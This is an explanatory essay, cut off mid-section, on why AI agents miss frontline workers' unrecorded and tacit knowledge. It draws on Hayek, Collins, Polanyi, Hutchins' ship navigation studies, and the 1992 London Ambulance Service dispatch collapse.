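# Why general-purpose AI agents miss what frontline workers know

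## What local knowledge is and what an AI agent starts with

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that plans and acts through software tools, and that its developers intend for many tasks and sites. The same agent can handle hospital supplies in one place and insurance claims in another if its instructions and tools are changed. Frontline workers are the people who do the work at a site or directly coordinate it, such as drivers, packers, nurses and dispatchers. They tend to know its local constraints, meaning limits on what will work or is acceptable there, some of which hold only at certain times. An agent that lacks such a constraint can make a plan that fits all its instructions and records but still fails at the site. This problem is older than AI, and economists, philosophers and sociologists have argued since the 1940s about what people on the spot know, how much of it they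 could tell anyone else, and whether a distant planner could use it.

In an invented example, an AI agent schedules a hospital's incoming supplies. It can read the purchase orders, the rear dock's calendar, the carriers' booking pages, the log of vehicles passing the gate, and a site plan that gives the longest trailer the dock can take as 13.6 metres. The agent books a trailer of that length, full of dialysis fluid, for 7.30 one Tuesday, when the calendar shows the dock free. When the trailer arrives, a tanker is filling the hospital's oxygen tank, and its hose and safety cordon take up the space a long trailer needs to turn. The trailer waits on the road for fifty minutes, and the fluid reaches the renal ward late. The tanker never appears in the dock calendar because the gas supplier sends it whenever the oxygen gauge reads low. The porters all know this, and they know that a short truck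 can still get in while the tanker unloads. When they made the bookings themselves, by phone, they asked for a short truck on mornings when the tanker was coming or told the carrier to come after nine, but no system records that rule.

Everything in the agent's records was true. The site plan and the calendar show work as imagined, which is the job as procedures and designers describe it. The porters deal with work as done, which is the job as people carry it out.

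### What the agent has and what the porters have

An agent starts with general knowledge from its training. Developers fit a language model to an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and finish tasks. It learns a great deal this way, such as that oxygen feeds fires, that dialysis patients cannot wait long, and that a long trailer needs room to swing. The hospital adds instructions (keep three days' stock, avoid weekend charges), tools for querying a database or booking a slot, and permission to read certain records. The agent then works in a loop, reading what it has, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Some operators also keep notes for it from earlier jobs, or give it "skills". *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes these as collections of instructions, examples, scripts and resources for recurring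 work.

Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Desk* that unwritten knowledge cannot, by definition, be in the text on which a language model trains. They think video would add only part of it, since a camera does not capture how a nuclear fuel capsule feels through a precision tool. An agent's information about a particular dock must come from a record, a sensor or somebody's message.

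The porters on the dock can see the tanker, and its driver rang their lodge the evening before. They remember the trailer that got wedged against the cordon two winters ago, and colleagues coming off the night shift tell them what has changed. If the delivery fails, the stranded driver and the renal ward both complain to them. Such consequences make people careful about whose advice they take. Hou and colleagues interviewed 12 laboratory and field scientists, including a doctoral student who operates on rats for eight hours or more at a stretch, after months of training the animals. He weighed any time AI might save him against the harm one wrong answer would do.

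The best-known account of the kind of knowledge the porters have is *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945). Hayek distinguishes scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include knowing that a machine is partly idle, or that there is surplus stock to draw on when supplies fail. He also describes a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, and an estate agent whose knowledge is almost entirely of temporary opportunities.

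Hayek, arguing against central economic planning, gave two reasons why a central authority could not use such knowledge directly. First, the authority works from statistics, which lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, any of which could determine the right decision. Second, circumstances keep changing. Even a large mechanised plant keeps running because people make new arrangements every day in response to facts they did not have the day before. He concluded that decisions that depend on local circumstances should go to the "man on the spot".

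Hayek also thought the man on the spot needs information about the wider economy, which he can get from prices. A rise in the price of tin shows its users that it has become scarcer, and they don't need to know why. The porters have no similar signal to show them that the short truck they ask for will leave a clinic across town without one, but an agent that schedules for both sites can tell. Either a porter or an agent deciding alone at the hospital would therefore lack important information.

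### Four reasons a fact may be missing

To say that the agent "didn't know" about the tanker is to run together several situations that need different repairs.

Sometimes a record exists but the agent does not find it. A porter may have described the tanker problem in a memo, but the memo is in a folder the agent is not allowed to open, or has a title that a search for "dock" does not match. Better search, wider permissions and someone to remove outdated versions would all help. People miss records too. Hou and colleagues heard about shelves of laboratory binders that often went unread, and about documentation so dense and changeable that it confused its intended readers. A more capable model should help more with this repair than with any other, since an agent can read every binder.

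Often someone could state a fact in a sentence, but nobody has recorded it. The oxygen rule is an example of this unrecorded knowledge. The remedy is to ask the right person or get them to write it down. Neither requires any advance in AI, but someone has to realise that there is something to ask.

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades studying how scientists learn to build lasers and make delicate measurements, and he came to think that much of what he and others had been calling tacit was only unspoken. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, names this relational tacit knowledge, because whether it stays unspoken depends on the relation between the parties. It is, as Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, puts it in a reply to two reviewers, knowledge that is "tacit for no deep reason". ("Unrecorded" is the plainer word for it, and leaves "tacit" free for what people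 cannot fully put into words.)

Collins's reasons why people leave sayable things unsaid apply at the dock with little change. In what he calls mismatched saliences, a speaker never mentions something essential because he assumes the listener already knows it. The porters may suppose that anyone who books trailers for a hospital has heard about the oxygen. People also conceal some knowledge, as the laser scientists did when they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Other knowledge would take too much work to write out. Collins imagines an old warehouseman who could never list where everything is but walks straight to any part a customer describes. A firm could replace him with numbered racks and a good catalogue, but if he is reliable, it may reasonably decide not to.

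People also know things that they do not recognise as knowledge. One physicist whom Collins watched knew that certain leads in his laser had to be "short". He made them what he considered short, and the laser would not fire. The builders worked out only later that the leads' electrical inductance was what mattered, and that the limit was eight inches. Similarly, a porter who always waves long trailers round to the front, and has never wondered why, would be no help to an agent that asked about rules for the rear dock.

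*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins, in the warehouse case, blurs knowledge with what the knowledge is about. A catalogue does indeed leave out the old man's way of finding things, and Collins grants that it would do the job differently. The difference hardly matters to a hospital that only wants its parts found, as long as nobody moves the racks.

AI gives workers a new reason to withhold what they know. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), a preliminary draft, reports a large online survey experiment in which full-time US workers held back some of their expertise once they knew that workplace surveillance data can train AI to replicate it. Song and colleagues had 61 professionals work through a simulated task, then asked whether they would let others in an organisation reuse what they had written. Most people in both groups agreed, but fewer did so when the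 users would be AI systems (23 of 30) than when they would be human professionals (30 of 31). The participants were managers, marketers, sales staff and personnel officers in an online study, so the results are weak evidence about porters. Still, a hospital that wants its porters to write down the oxygen rule should expect some of them to ask what the record is for.

### Knowledge that resists telling

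Tacit knowledge in the stricter sense is knowledge that people show in skilled action and cannot fully put into words. The phrase everyone quotes is from Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, liked the example of cycling, and Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives the rule that keeps a rider upright. To correct a lean at angle α, the rider steers towards the lean along a curve whose radius r follows

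r ∝ v²/α

where v is the speed. The further the bicycle leans, the tighter the turn it needs; the faster it goes, the wider. Cyclists do this all day without being able to state it, and a beginner who has the formula by heart still falls off.

Polanyi's explanation concerns attention. A skilled person relies on many small clues while attending to what they add up to, and cannot attend to the clues themselves without spoiling the performance. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers, for example, can paralyse himself. Polanyi (1962) argues in *Tacit Knowing* that even when people teach a skill, their instruction always leaves a gap, which the pupil closes through his own effort by discovering something the teacher never told him. Written rules leave the same gap, because someone has to understand how a rule applies. A learner driver who has memorised the manual must still find out at the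 wheel what its sentences refer to. Polanyi concluded from this that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

Collins thinks this conclusion hides a distinction that is important for machines. Some tacit knowledge is somatic, meaning that people cannot follow it as instructions because of the limits of their bodies. Human reactions are too slow to use Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle. On a small asteroid with almost no gravity, the bicycle would topple so slowly that the rider could look up the correction in a booklet. A machine with quick sensors has no such limit, and Collins considers somatic knowledge generally easy to automate. Other tacit knowledge is collective, meaning that it belongs to a society and individuals pick it up by living there. The rule against walking too close to strangers is useless to anyone who cannot tell what "too close" means on a particular pavement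 in a particular crowd, and further rules cannot settle that. On his account, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

He claims only that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He wrote that in 2010, before language models had learned many social conventions from text, so his forecast now matters less than his distinction between somatic and collective knowledge. At the dock, backing a trailer through the gap beside the cordon takes largely somatic knowledge. Workers use collective knowledge to decide whether it is acceptable to make the renal ward wait another hour, or to send away a driver who has been on the road since four.

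Since a better form won't capture tacit knowledge, the hospital can leave the step that needs it to the person who has the skill. Or it can design another way to get the same result, as the catalogue does for the warehouse, or train a system on many examples of the work and check how the system performs.

Some knowledge described as tacit could be written down. A biochemist told Hou and colleagues that AI could not plan a whole experiment for her because it could not connect the stations in her laboratory and lacked the timeline and context. The study classifies this as tacit knowledge, but she could describe the order of the rooms and the length of each step, and partly did so in the interview. A floor plan and a schedule would supply much of what was missing. The interviews record what 12 people, several of them only occasional users, believed about AI tools. None of them had tested an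 agent that had access to the laboratory's records.

Finally, the situation may be so new that nobody knows the fact yet. Suppose the gas supplier switches to a longer tanker next month, and no one can say whether even a short truck will get past it. Search will not find the answer, and even the most forthcoming porter can only guess. Finding out requires someone or something that notices the change, a cautious trial with one truck, and a person at the dock with the authority to call it off. After the trial, the porters can state the fact, but it is unrecorded until one of them writes it down, and even then the agent may not find the record.

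### Will the gap last?

Agents will probably always lack part of what frontline workers know, because work keeps producing more of it. Hayek held that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", and a hospital changes its tankers, wards and staff faster than anyone updates the site plan. Collins adds that people leave things out because they don't realize others need to be told, which he calls mismatched salience. To remove every such gap, everyone would need access to everything everyone else knows, which he thinks is feasible only for small groups who live or work closely together, such as married couples and platoons.

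Others expect the gap to close as records, memory and models improve. Hayek's objection about form has weakened since 1945, because an agent need not work from aggregates. It can read the entry for each vehicle, and it could easily infer the oxygen rule from a gate log that shows long trailers waiting on the mornings when a tanker signed in. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks for inferences of this kind. The gas supplier's gauge is already a sensor. Even the scientists who doubted AI's judgement hoped it would preserve their laboratories' knowledge. "No one likes to do documentation when you're actually working," one told Hou and colleagues, and the biochemist imagined a system that would note her mistake and warn the next person who reached the same step.

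Collins concludes that anyone can make a given piece of relational knowledge explicit, but nobody can make all of it explicit at once, which partly supports both expectations. If he is right, they differ over whether a site produces new constraints faster than the agent learns of them. They also have different implications for experienced workers who depart from an algorithm's plan. If the gap lasts, those departures should keep improving results even at sites that have rich records and have used the system for a long time. If the gap is closing, the departures should become less valuable as the records fill up, and a growing share of them should turn out to be habit or error.

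## How knowledge is spread across people, tools and routines

Any porter at the hospital could state the oxygen rule, but it is harder to say who holds the knowledge needed to apply it on a given day. The tanker's driver rings the porters' lodge the evening before a delivery, whoever picks up the phone tells the others, and the porter who handles bookings changes the next morning's trailer to a short truck. Nobody designed this sequence, and a porter describing his job to a visitor might leave most of it out. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed a theory of such arrangements, called distributed cognition, in the 1980s and 1990s. It holds that people, tools and routines do a task's thinking together, so they should be studied as a whole.

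Hutchins, a civilian scientist at a US Navy laboratory, went aboard a ship to study how individual navigators think. He saw only after his first period at sea how much of the thinking went on between them. His book *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) follows the navigation team of a helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*, as it enters San Diego harbour.

### Fixing a ship's position

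The crew of a large ship near land must keep track of its position. In *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of the book, Charles Bazerman describes the routine for doing this, called the fix cycle, which a team of up to ten people usually repeats every three minutes. One sailor announces over the intercom when to take bearings. A bearing taker on each side of the ship finds agreed landmarks through a telescopic sight with a compass scale and reads off the direction of each in degrees. The bearing takers report these numbers to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter, standing beside him, sets each number on a protractor-like arm and draws a line on the chart through that landmark, and the point where the lines cross is the ship's position.

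To do the same thing by calculation, the plotter would need the coordinates of two landmarks, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and their bearings θ₁ and θ₂, measured clockwise from north. He would then solve

x₁ − x = (y₁ − y) tan θ₁
x₂ − x = (y₂ − y) tan θ₂

for the ship's position (x, y). With the chart he draws two lines and looks. The surveyors who made the chart did much of the work years earlier, and what remains is a job for a ruler and a pair of eyes. Hutchins's view of such tools is that they don't strengthen anyone's mental powers. They replace a hard problem with a different one that people find easy.

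Routines can hold knowledge too. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, describes how navigators work out a ship's speed. They divide the number of yards covered in three minutes by 100 to get knots, so a ship that has moved 1,200 yards is doing about 12 knots. This works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards. Part of the method is therefore in the timetable. If a manager moved the fixes to every four minutes to save labour, dividing by 100 would no longer give the speed in knots, and nothing in the timetable would show that the interval mattered.

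### What the team knows that its members do not

On a ship's navigation team, a bearing taker can report the direction of a lighthouse without knowing where the ship is. The plotter works out the ship's position from numbers that other people read out. Senior members may understand every job on the team, yet Bazerman notes that nobody is aware of everything going on at any one moment.

So far this is an ordinary division of labour. A breakdown gave Hutchins a stronger case. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes what happened when an engineering failure disabled the ship's gyrocompass while it was entering harbour. The sights now gave each landmark's angle from the ship's bow instead of from north. For every line on the chart, someone had to work out

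true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

where the last two terms correct a magnetic compass for the ship's own magnetism and for the difference between magnetic and true north. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a stable way of sharing out the sums. It looked like something a good designer would have drawn up. Some of it did come from conscious thought, but the division of the mental work came largely from each man adjusting to what seemed to be needed at his own station. Hutchins concludes that the organisation found the solution before any of its members did. They may have learned it afterwards, by seeing what they were already doing.

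Interviewing every sailor during those minutes would not have revealed the new procedure, because none of them knew it yet. The same may be true of a dock. If the porters have developed a routine for tanker mornings without planning it, each may know only his own part and be unable to state a rule.

### Catching errors and training newcomers

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed and recorded navigation teams at work on several ships. The teams had surprisingly high error rates, but they caught and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves, and their results were satisfactory. "Virtually all" is an impression from close observation, because the paper gives no counts and the observers may also have missed some errors.

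Seifert and Hutchins list what someone needs to catch another person's error, which is access to the mistake or some sign of it, enough knowledge to expect something different, and attention to spare. Seeing the task from a different angle also helps. The fix cycle supplies all of these. Two lines are enough to give a position, but the plotter always draws a third. The three lines form a small triangle, and a bad bearing makes it visibly larger. The bearing taker may see the number as only three digits on a scale, but the plotter has to treat it as a direction, so he notices when it makes no sense. He also knows how such errors arise because he has usually taken bearings himself, since sailors start with that job before moving up to recording and plotting. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody planned this overlap.

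People catch other errors by overhearing them. Team members watch and listen to one another's work, and each seems to take responsibility for any part they can contribute to.

Newcomers also learn by being corrected. A novice was once asked how far west his ship, which lay directly west of its harbour at noon, could go and still be back by four. He measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour mouth. A more experienced sailor who was watching pointed out that the trip home from there would take the full four hours, leaving no time to get there. The novice had answered a more familiar question, about how far away a place is, and from his mistake the experienced sailor could see exactly what he still had to learn. Seifert and Hutchins conclude from cases like this that a working group has to reproduce itself while it does its work, because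 experienced people leave and beginners replace them.

All of this has drawbacks. Work that everyone can overhear is distracting, and a crew under pressure makes more errors just when it has less attention for catching them. Some ships appoint an evaluator who only checks the work, which catches more errors but takes a skilled navigator away from the calculations. Hutchins also simulated communities of simple neural networks that had to interpret the same situation, and was surprised to find that more communication was not always better.

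### People and machines as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods reached a similar view through work on industrial control rooms. In the early 1980s they set out cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew largely out of nuclear power. Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, counts the 1979 Three Mile Island accident among the failures that prompted it. The field's basic unit is the joint cognitive system, in which people and machines are treated as one system that must keep a process under control. A person using a tool qualifies, as do two people working together, but a person alone does not.

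The definition of a "cognitive" system has changed over the years. Hollnagel and Woods's early definition, which *Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2017) quotes, required goal-directed behaviour based on manipulating symbols and on knowledge of the world. The later one, as Baxter gives it, requires that the system can change its behaviour in response to experience and so stay in control. Under that definition, it matters little whether a porter, an agent or a whiteboard holds a particular fact, as long as the work gets done.

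Baxter explains that the analyst decides where such a system ends by looking at its purpose. If the purpose is to fill the dock calendar without clashes, the system consists of the agent, the calendar and the carriers' booking pages, and it worked perfectly on the morning of the tanker. A system for getting dialysis fluid to the renal ward on time also includes the oxygen gauge, the tanker driver's phone call, the porters and the cordon. A hospital that buys an agent to fill the calendar may believe it has bought one that will get the fluid to the ward on time.

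Engineers in this tradition also insist on studying work as done, and they treat work as imagined as a description that may be wrong. According to AcaWiki's summary, Hutchins found that even in the navy, which has regulations for nearly everything, the real division of labour looked very little like the official one, because people kept helping with each other's tasks. Work on a hospital dock, which has far fewer written procedures, is unlikely to match its job descriptions any better.

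In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman explained why the two kinds of work differ. She argued that people use plans as a resource when they act, but that plans do not determine what they do. A canoeist about to run some rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut back to the right. Once in the rapids, she responds to the current, and the plan is useful if it has put her in a good position to use her skill. Suchman's main evidence came from people struggling with a photocopier that had a built-in help system. The designers had given the machine a plan of the copying task, but it could track the users' progress only through events such as button presses. It could not detect their talk or puzzled looks, so when they made a mistake that happened to fit the plan, it gave them the next instruction as if nothing had gone wrong.

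The agent's 7.30 booking is a plan in this sense, and it is fine as a resource. A porter who saw it on Monday evening could have changed the truck. The booking did harm because nobody at the dock had a chance to treat it as provisional.

People who work alongside automation may also find their own part getting harder, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with those they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also gets less practice, because the machine handles the easy cases on which people build skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2024) restates another of her ironies, that a firm installs automatic control because it is cheaper or more reliable than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working. At the dock, the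 porters who used to prevent the problem with a phone call now first hear of it when a 13.6-metre trailer is blocking the road.

### What stops when an agent takes over a role

Together, these studies suggest how an agent can do a job correctly and still leave the site worse off. Managers first describe a role by its outputs. For the porter who made the bookings, these are a carrier, a time and a vehicle for each delivery. This description is natural because other departments receive these outputs and a software supplier can promise to deliver them. The agent then takes over producing them, and may well do so faster and with fewer mistakes.

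But the porter did other things while he was booking. Sitting in the lodge, he overheard the tanker driver's call. He reminded the carrier's clerk that long trailers were no good on oxygen mornings, and after a while the clerk began to ask. He checked the next day's list against what he could see from the window, and when a load was going to be late, he rang the ward so the nurses could draw on their reserve. None of this was in his job description. When the agent took over the bookings, he no longer had a reason to do most of it, so it stopped, although nobody had decided that it should.

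The agent seems to work well in its first weeks because no tanker comes on most mornings. When a trailer does get stuck, the driver and the renal ward suffer, but the booking log still shows a valid slot and a suitable vehicle. New porters used to learn the oxygen rule by listening to someone make the bookings, much as the novice navigator learned with an older sailor beside him. After a few years of staff turnover, some porters may not know the rule.

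*On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge* examines the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground off Nantucket in 1995, and argues that automation delays the consequences of errors and the chance to detect them. US accident investigators found that the cable to the ship's satellite antenna had come loose. The receiver then estimated the position from speed and heading, and for more than thirty hours the officers followed a track that drifted about 17 miles from the true one. They had other means of checking but relied on the automated position. On the *Palau*, by contrast, a third line on the chart would have exposed a bad bearing within minutes.

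The full chain, from job description to late delivery, is still an inference, and it can fail at several points. Some side work may continue for other reasons. If the porters have to set out the tanker's cordon, for example, they will still talk about the tanker whoever makes the bookings. Some side work is only habit, and nobody will miss it. The agent also removes some faults of the old arrangement, such as leaving the clinic across town without a short truck. The chain is most likely to hold where checking and reminding depended on the task that the agent took over. Overhearing seems especially likely to be lost, and sociologists who studied control rooms found that staff there relied on it too.

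An inexpensive fix, based on Seifert and Hutchins's conditions for catching errors, would be for the agent to send the next day's bookings, with vehicle lengths, to a screen beside the lodge telephone. The porter could then see the plan when he takes the tanker driver's call, which is when he knows enough to spot the problem. Keeping his attention would be harder, because he will probably stop reading the screen if it lists forty bookings and thirty-nine are always fine.

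### Is it more than people talking to each other?

Critics of distributed cognition have replied that all this is just a grander name for ordinary individual knowledge plus communication. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admires Hutchins's account of navigation but sees no need for the theory. He argues that the description of the navigators' work would be just as convincing without any reference to computation or cognition. Sociologists had been explaining how people coordinate their work for decades before cognitive scientists introduced new terms for it.

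Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* reviews philosophers' arguments about who does the knowing. Ronald Giere accepts "distributed cognition" as a technical term, but he places knowledge of the ship's position in the head of the plotter and perhaps one or two others, not on the chart or spread through the team. Robert Rupert grants that people's thinking depends heavily on their surroundings, which is enough to justify studying those surroundings, but he sees nothing to gain from calling the whole arrangement a mind. Blomberg doubts that the team is as tightly connected as the theory seems to need, since the bearing takers and the plotter are linked only by a telephone line carrying short messages. Hutchins later conceded that his book had given a "profoundly incomplete" answer to how cognitive properties arise from people's interaction with their surroundings.

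Defenders of distributed cognition can concede the term to philosophers and still keep the method. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, argue that the choice of unit of analysis determines what a researcher will find, and their best example is an airspeed dial. A designer who asks what a pilot needs to know will answer "the airspeed", which a moving strip of numbers displays very well. Hutchins flew with airline crews, took their training courses and found that pilots rarely think of their speed as a number. They look at where the needle is in relation to the speeds that matter at that stage of the flight. The makers of digital cockpits had removed this feature without knowing it was there, and Boeing went back to a drawn copy of the old dial on the 737-700. Pilots also leave a test pattern showing on the weather radar to remind themselves that a fuel transfer is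 in progress. A designer who removed the test pattern would also remove this reminder, which isn't in any specification of the radar.

These examples come from observation, and Hollan and colleagues were still planning the eye-movement experiments that could show how much the pilots had lost. Still, the examples answer Button on the point that matters to a designer. If the navy moved the recorder to another deck and gave him a perfect data link to the plotter, everyone would know as much as before and every number would arrive. But the plotter would no longer hear the recorder repeat the bearings or be at hand to query one. A designer who had listed only what each person knows and what messages each is supposed to send would have had no reason to expect this, even though a critic could rightly describe it as a loss of communication. Blomberg accepts that the approach is unproblematic for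 designing technology in a particular workplace.

### Language-model agents

Some researchers now apply distributed cognition to language-model agents, but they disagree over what belongs inside the system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, concentrates on the "harness", the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and limits. Citing Hutchins, it argues that what an agent can know and do depends on its memory stores, skills, communication protocols, tools and monitoring systems as well as the model. This is a fair application of the idea that a tool changes the problem its user has to solve, and it explains why the same model may do well at one site and badly at another. But everything in that list is software, so an engineer who drew the system's boundary there could improve every component without finding out about the porters' lodge.

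*Contextual Memory Intelligence* (2025) criticizes distributed cognition for describing how groups remember without saying what to build. It proposes a memory that stores decisions with their reasons, keeps successive versions of those reasons, and detects when they no longer fit the circumstances. At the dock, an entry reading "short truck, because the tanker's hose blocks the turn" would be more useful than "short truck on Tuesdays", because anyone could see that it needed review when the gas supplier changed its tanker. Somebody would still have to enter the reason, and the porter who used to give it over the phone no longer makes the call.

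*Channels and Substrates* (2026) goes further and criticises the habit of inserting AI into a workflow as an independent agent. It recommends building computation into the instruments and displays that people already share. For the hospital, that might mean a board at the dock that shows the oxygen gauge next to the day's bookings and warns when a long trailer and a low reading fall on the same morning. The porters and the new starter beside them would see the clash, but the carriers' clerks and the clinic across town would not unless someone also connected the board to the booking system.

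## What happened when dispatch was automated

A dispatcher decides which vehicle goes to which job and tracks the vehicles while they are out. Ambulance services began automating parts of this work in the 1980s, and researchers can check the results against how long patients waited and how ill they turned out to be. The evidence covers two judgements, which vehicle to send and which patient needs it most, and experienced staff do much better at one than the other.

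### What dispatchers do besides matching vehicles to calls

Around 1990 the sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff studied the control rooms of the London Underground, where a controller ran the trains on a line and an announcer told waiting passengers when to expect one. Martin's *Control Rooms*, a review of such studies, explains that the timetable gave the controller and announcer only a basic plan. Small delays kept disrupting it, and the controller revised it as he went, for example by letting two trains swap places. He rarely stopped to tell the announcer. The announcer listened to the controller's calls to drivers, watched the same strip of lights that showed where the trains were, and used both to decide what to announce. The controller helped by wording his side of a call so that the announcer could follow it.

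Announcers also signalled to controllers. AcaWiki's summary of Heath and Luff's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design* describes a controller who was on the phone and had missed a crisis on the line. The announcer glanced rapidly back and forth between the line display and the camera monitor to get his attention. In *Collaboration and control*, Heath and Luff (1992) suggest that some control-room technology may fail because its designers paid too little attention to ordinary working practice of this kind.

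In 1996 Martin, Bowers and Wastell spent about 40 person-days in the ambulance control room of a British region of 2.5 million people, which had between 30 and 70 ambulances on duty at any time. When a call came in, the computer listed the ambulances based nearest to it and marked the closest free one in blue. Their paper, *The Interactional Affordances of Technology*, reports that dispatchers often sent that one. But sending the closest ambulance can leave its own area without one that could reach the next patient in time, so dispatchers sometimes sent one from further away.

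Dispatchers had other reasons for passing over the blue one too. Its crew might be overdue a meal break, near the end of a shift, or just back from a harrowing accident. It might lack the right equipment. The computer measured distance in a straight line, so the nearest ambulance might be behind roadworks or on the wrong side of a motorway. A database could hold some of this, such as shift times and equipment, but a dispatcher would still have to decide how much weight to give each item. On a quiet afternoon, a dispatcher can spare a shaken crew, but will send them to a serious road accident if no one else is free. Martin and colleagues found no fixed ranking of these considerations, and noticed that they mattered most when calls were coming fastest and dispatchers had least time to think. Dispatchers then shouted suggestions to each other, and supervisors took over some of the calls.

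This control room was quite heavily computerised and regularly beat the government's response targets. Its software made suggestions, and dispatchers decided whether to follow them. The researchers did not measure how often dispatchers rejected a suggestion or whether patients benefited when they did, so the study shows what dispatchers considered but not how much good it did.

### London, October 1992

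Four years earlier, London had tried to take most of these decisions away from dispatchers. The London Ambulance Service covered just over 600 square miles and had been handling its 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day on paper. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how a control assistant wrote the details of each call on a form, looked up the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague then picked out duplicate calls and passed each form to the allocator for one of three divisions. The allocator chose an ambulance using the forms kept in a box for each vehicle and what the radio operator had heard from crews. The paper system was slow and relied heavily on memory, and everyone who gave evidence to the inquiry wanted to replace it.

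In the new design, a radio tracking system reported each ambulance's location, and crews pressed buttons on a terminal to show whether they were on the way, at the scene or free. The software then proposed the nearest available ambulance. If it could arrive within 11 minutes, the person who had answered the call could send it. A specialist allocator would step in only when no ambulance was close enough. Managers also expected the system to stop stations and crews from deciding among themselves which vehicle would go, a practice they considered outdated.

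All of this depended on nearly perfect information about every vehicle. The radio system had blackspots and clogged up at shift changes. Crews busy with a patient forgot to press a button, or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. For months this did limited harm, because the control room used only part of the software. Each call was printed out. In each division, an allocator, a radio operator and a dispatcher worked together to correct the vehicles' status by hand and override proposals they could see were wrong.

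At 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, managers put the full design into operation. They removed the paper, rearranged the room, separated the allocators from the radio operators, merged the three divisions into one and told staff to use only the ambulances the software proposed.

The early load was light, and staff could still cope with the errors. As calls increased, the software held the wrong position or status for more and more vehicles, and each error made others likelier:

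1. The software sent two ambulances to one patient, or a distant ambulance when a closer one was free. That left fewer to send to the next call.
2. When a crew's button presses did not arrive in the expected order, the software put a call that the crew was already dealing with back on the waiting list.
3. Every mismatch produced an exception message for staff to sort out. Messages that nobody dealt with produced more messages, until they were scrolling off the top of the screen.
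4. The growing lists slowed the computers, and so did the search for ambulances, which took more calculation as the free ones got further away.
5. Patients who had waited too long rang again. At the worst point, callers waited an average of about ten minutes for someone to answer.
6. Frustrated crews pressed buttons in the wrong order or took other vehicles, so the information got worse still.

Managers had also told staff to keep voice calls to a minimum, which freed the radio channels for data. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry found that reducing the calls cancelled out this benefit, because staff had been using them to correct wrong allocations. The service carried fewer patients on each of those two days than on an average day that October. On the afternoon of the 27th, the control room went back to its half-manual method.

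The software worked the same way before and during the collapse, but the new arrangement had taken away most of the staff's chances to correct it. This is the best evidence that their corrections had mattered. However, managers changed at least eight things that morning, and too few people were answering calls, so nobody can say how much of the collapse came from the loss of corrections.

Most of what the allocators had known was ordinary. They knew, for example, that an ambulance was really in Camden, or that its crew had finished ten minutes ago, because a radio operator beside them had just spoken to the crew. No one recorded this knowledge, and it changed minute by minute for some 300 vehicles.

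### Failures that local knowledge would not have prevented

London's system would probably have failed even if its designers had understood the control room perfectly. Consultants had advised the service to allow 19 months for an existing software package and much longer for a new system. Managers chose a new system and gave it less than a year. The winning bid was about £700,000 below the next one. The small firm that wrote the dispatch software for £35,000 had never built anything like it. The project had no full-time manager. Nobody tested the whole system under full load, and 81 reported faults were still open on launch day. For months, an error in one formula had caused the system to miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

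A second breakdown, on 4 November, was caused by a programming mistake. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that took up a little of the server's memory every time an ambulance went out and never released it. Shortly after two in the morning, the memory ran out and the system locked up. The backup server did not take over, because the supplier had set it up only for the paperless version. By then staff were choosing ambulances themselves again, with advice from the stations. This did not prevent the crash, but it allowed them to go back to paper that same night, while few calls were coming in.

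Local practice also caused some of the trouble. When a station sent a different ambulance from the one the software had chosen, the system generated another exception message. The station may have had a good reason, such as a crew that knew the estate, or it may have been sharing out the work as it always had. The inquiry did not measure whether the stations' choices got help to patients sooner. It criticised managers for believing that software could force people to change how they worked, and found only circumstantial evidence for the managers' claim that crews had sabotaged the system.

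The inquiry team still thought computer-aided dispatch was a sound idea and recommended building another system in stages. The software would first give allocators reliable information, and they would keep making the decisions. Later it would also offer suggestions. Call takers would send ambulances themselves only once everyone trusted those suggestions. London adopted computer-aided dispatch again, and depended on it enough that an outage led to a formal investigation (London Ambulance Service, *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage*, 2017).

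### When call handlers overrule a protocol

Before anyone chooses an ambulance, someone decides over the phone how urgent the call is. Many services use a protocol, a fixed series of questions whose answers produce a priority code. In London, staff could override the code if they thought a patient needed a faster or larger response. An experienced call handler might hear something in a caller's voice that the questions don't cover.

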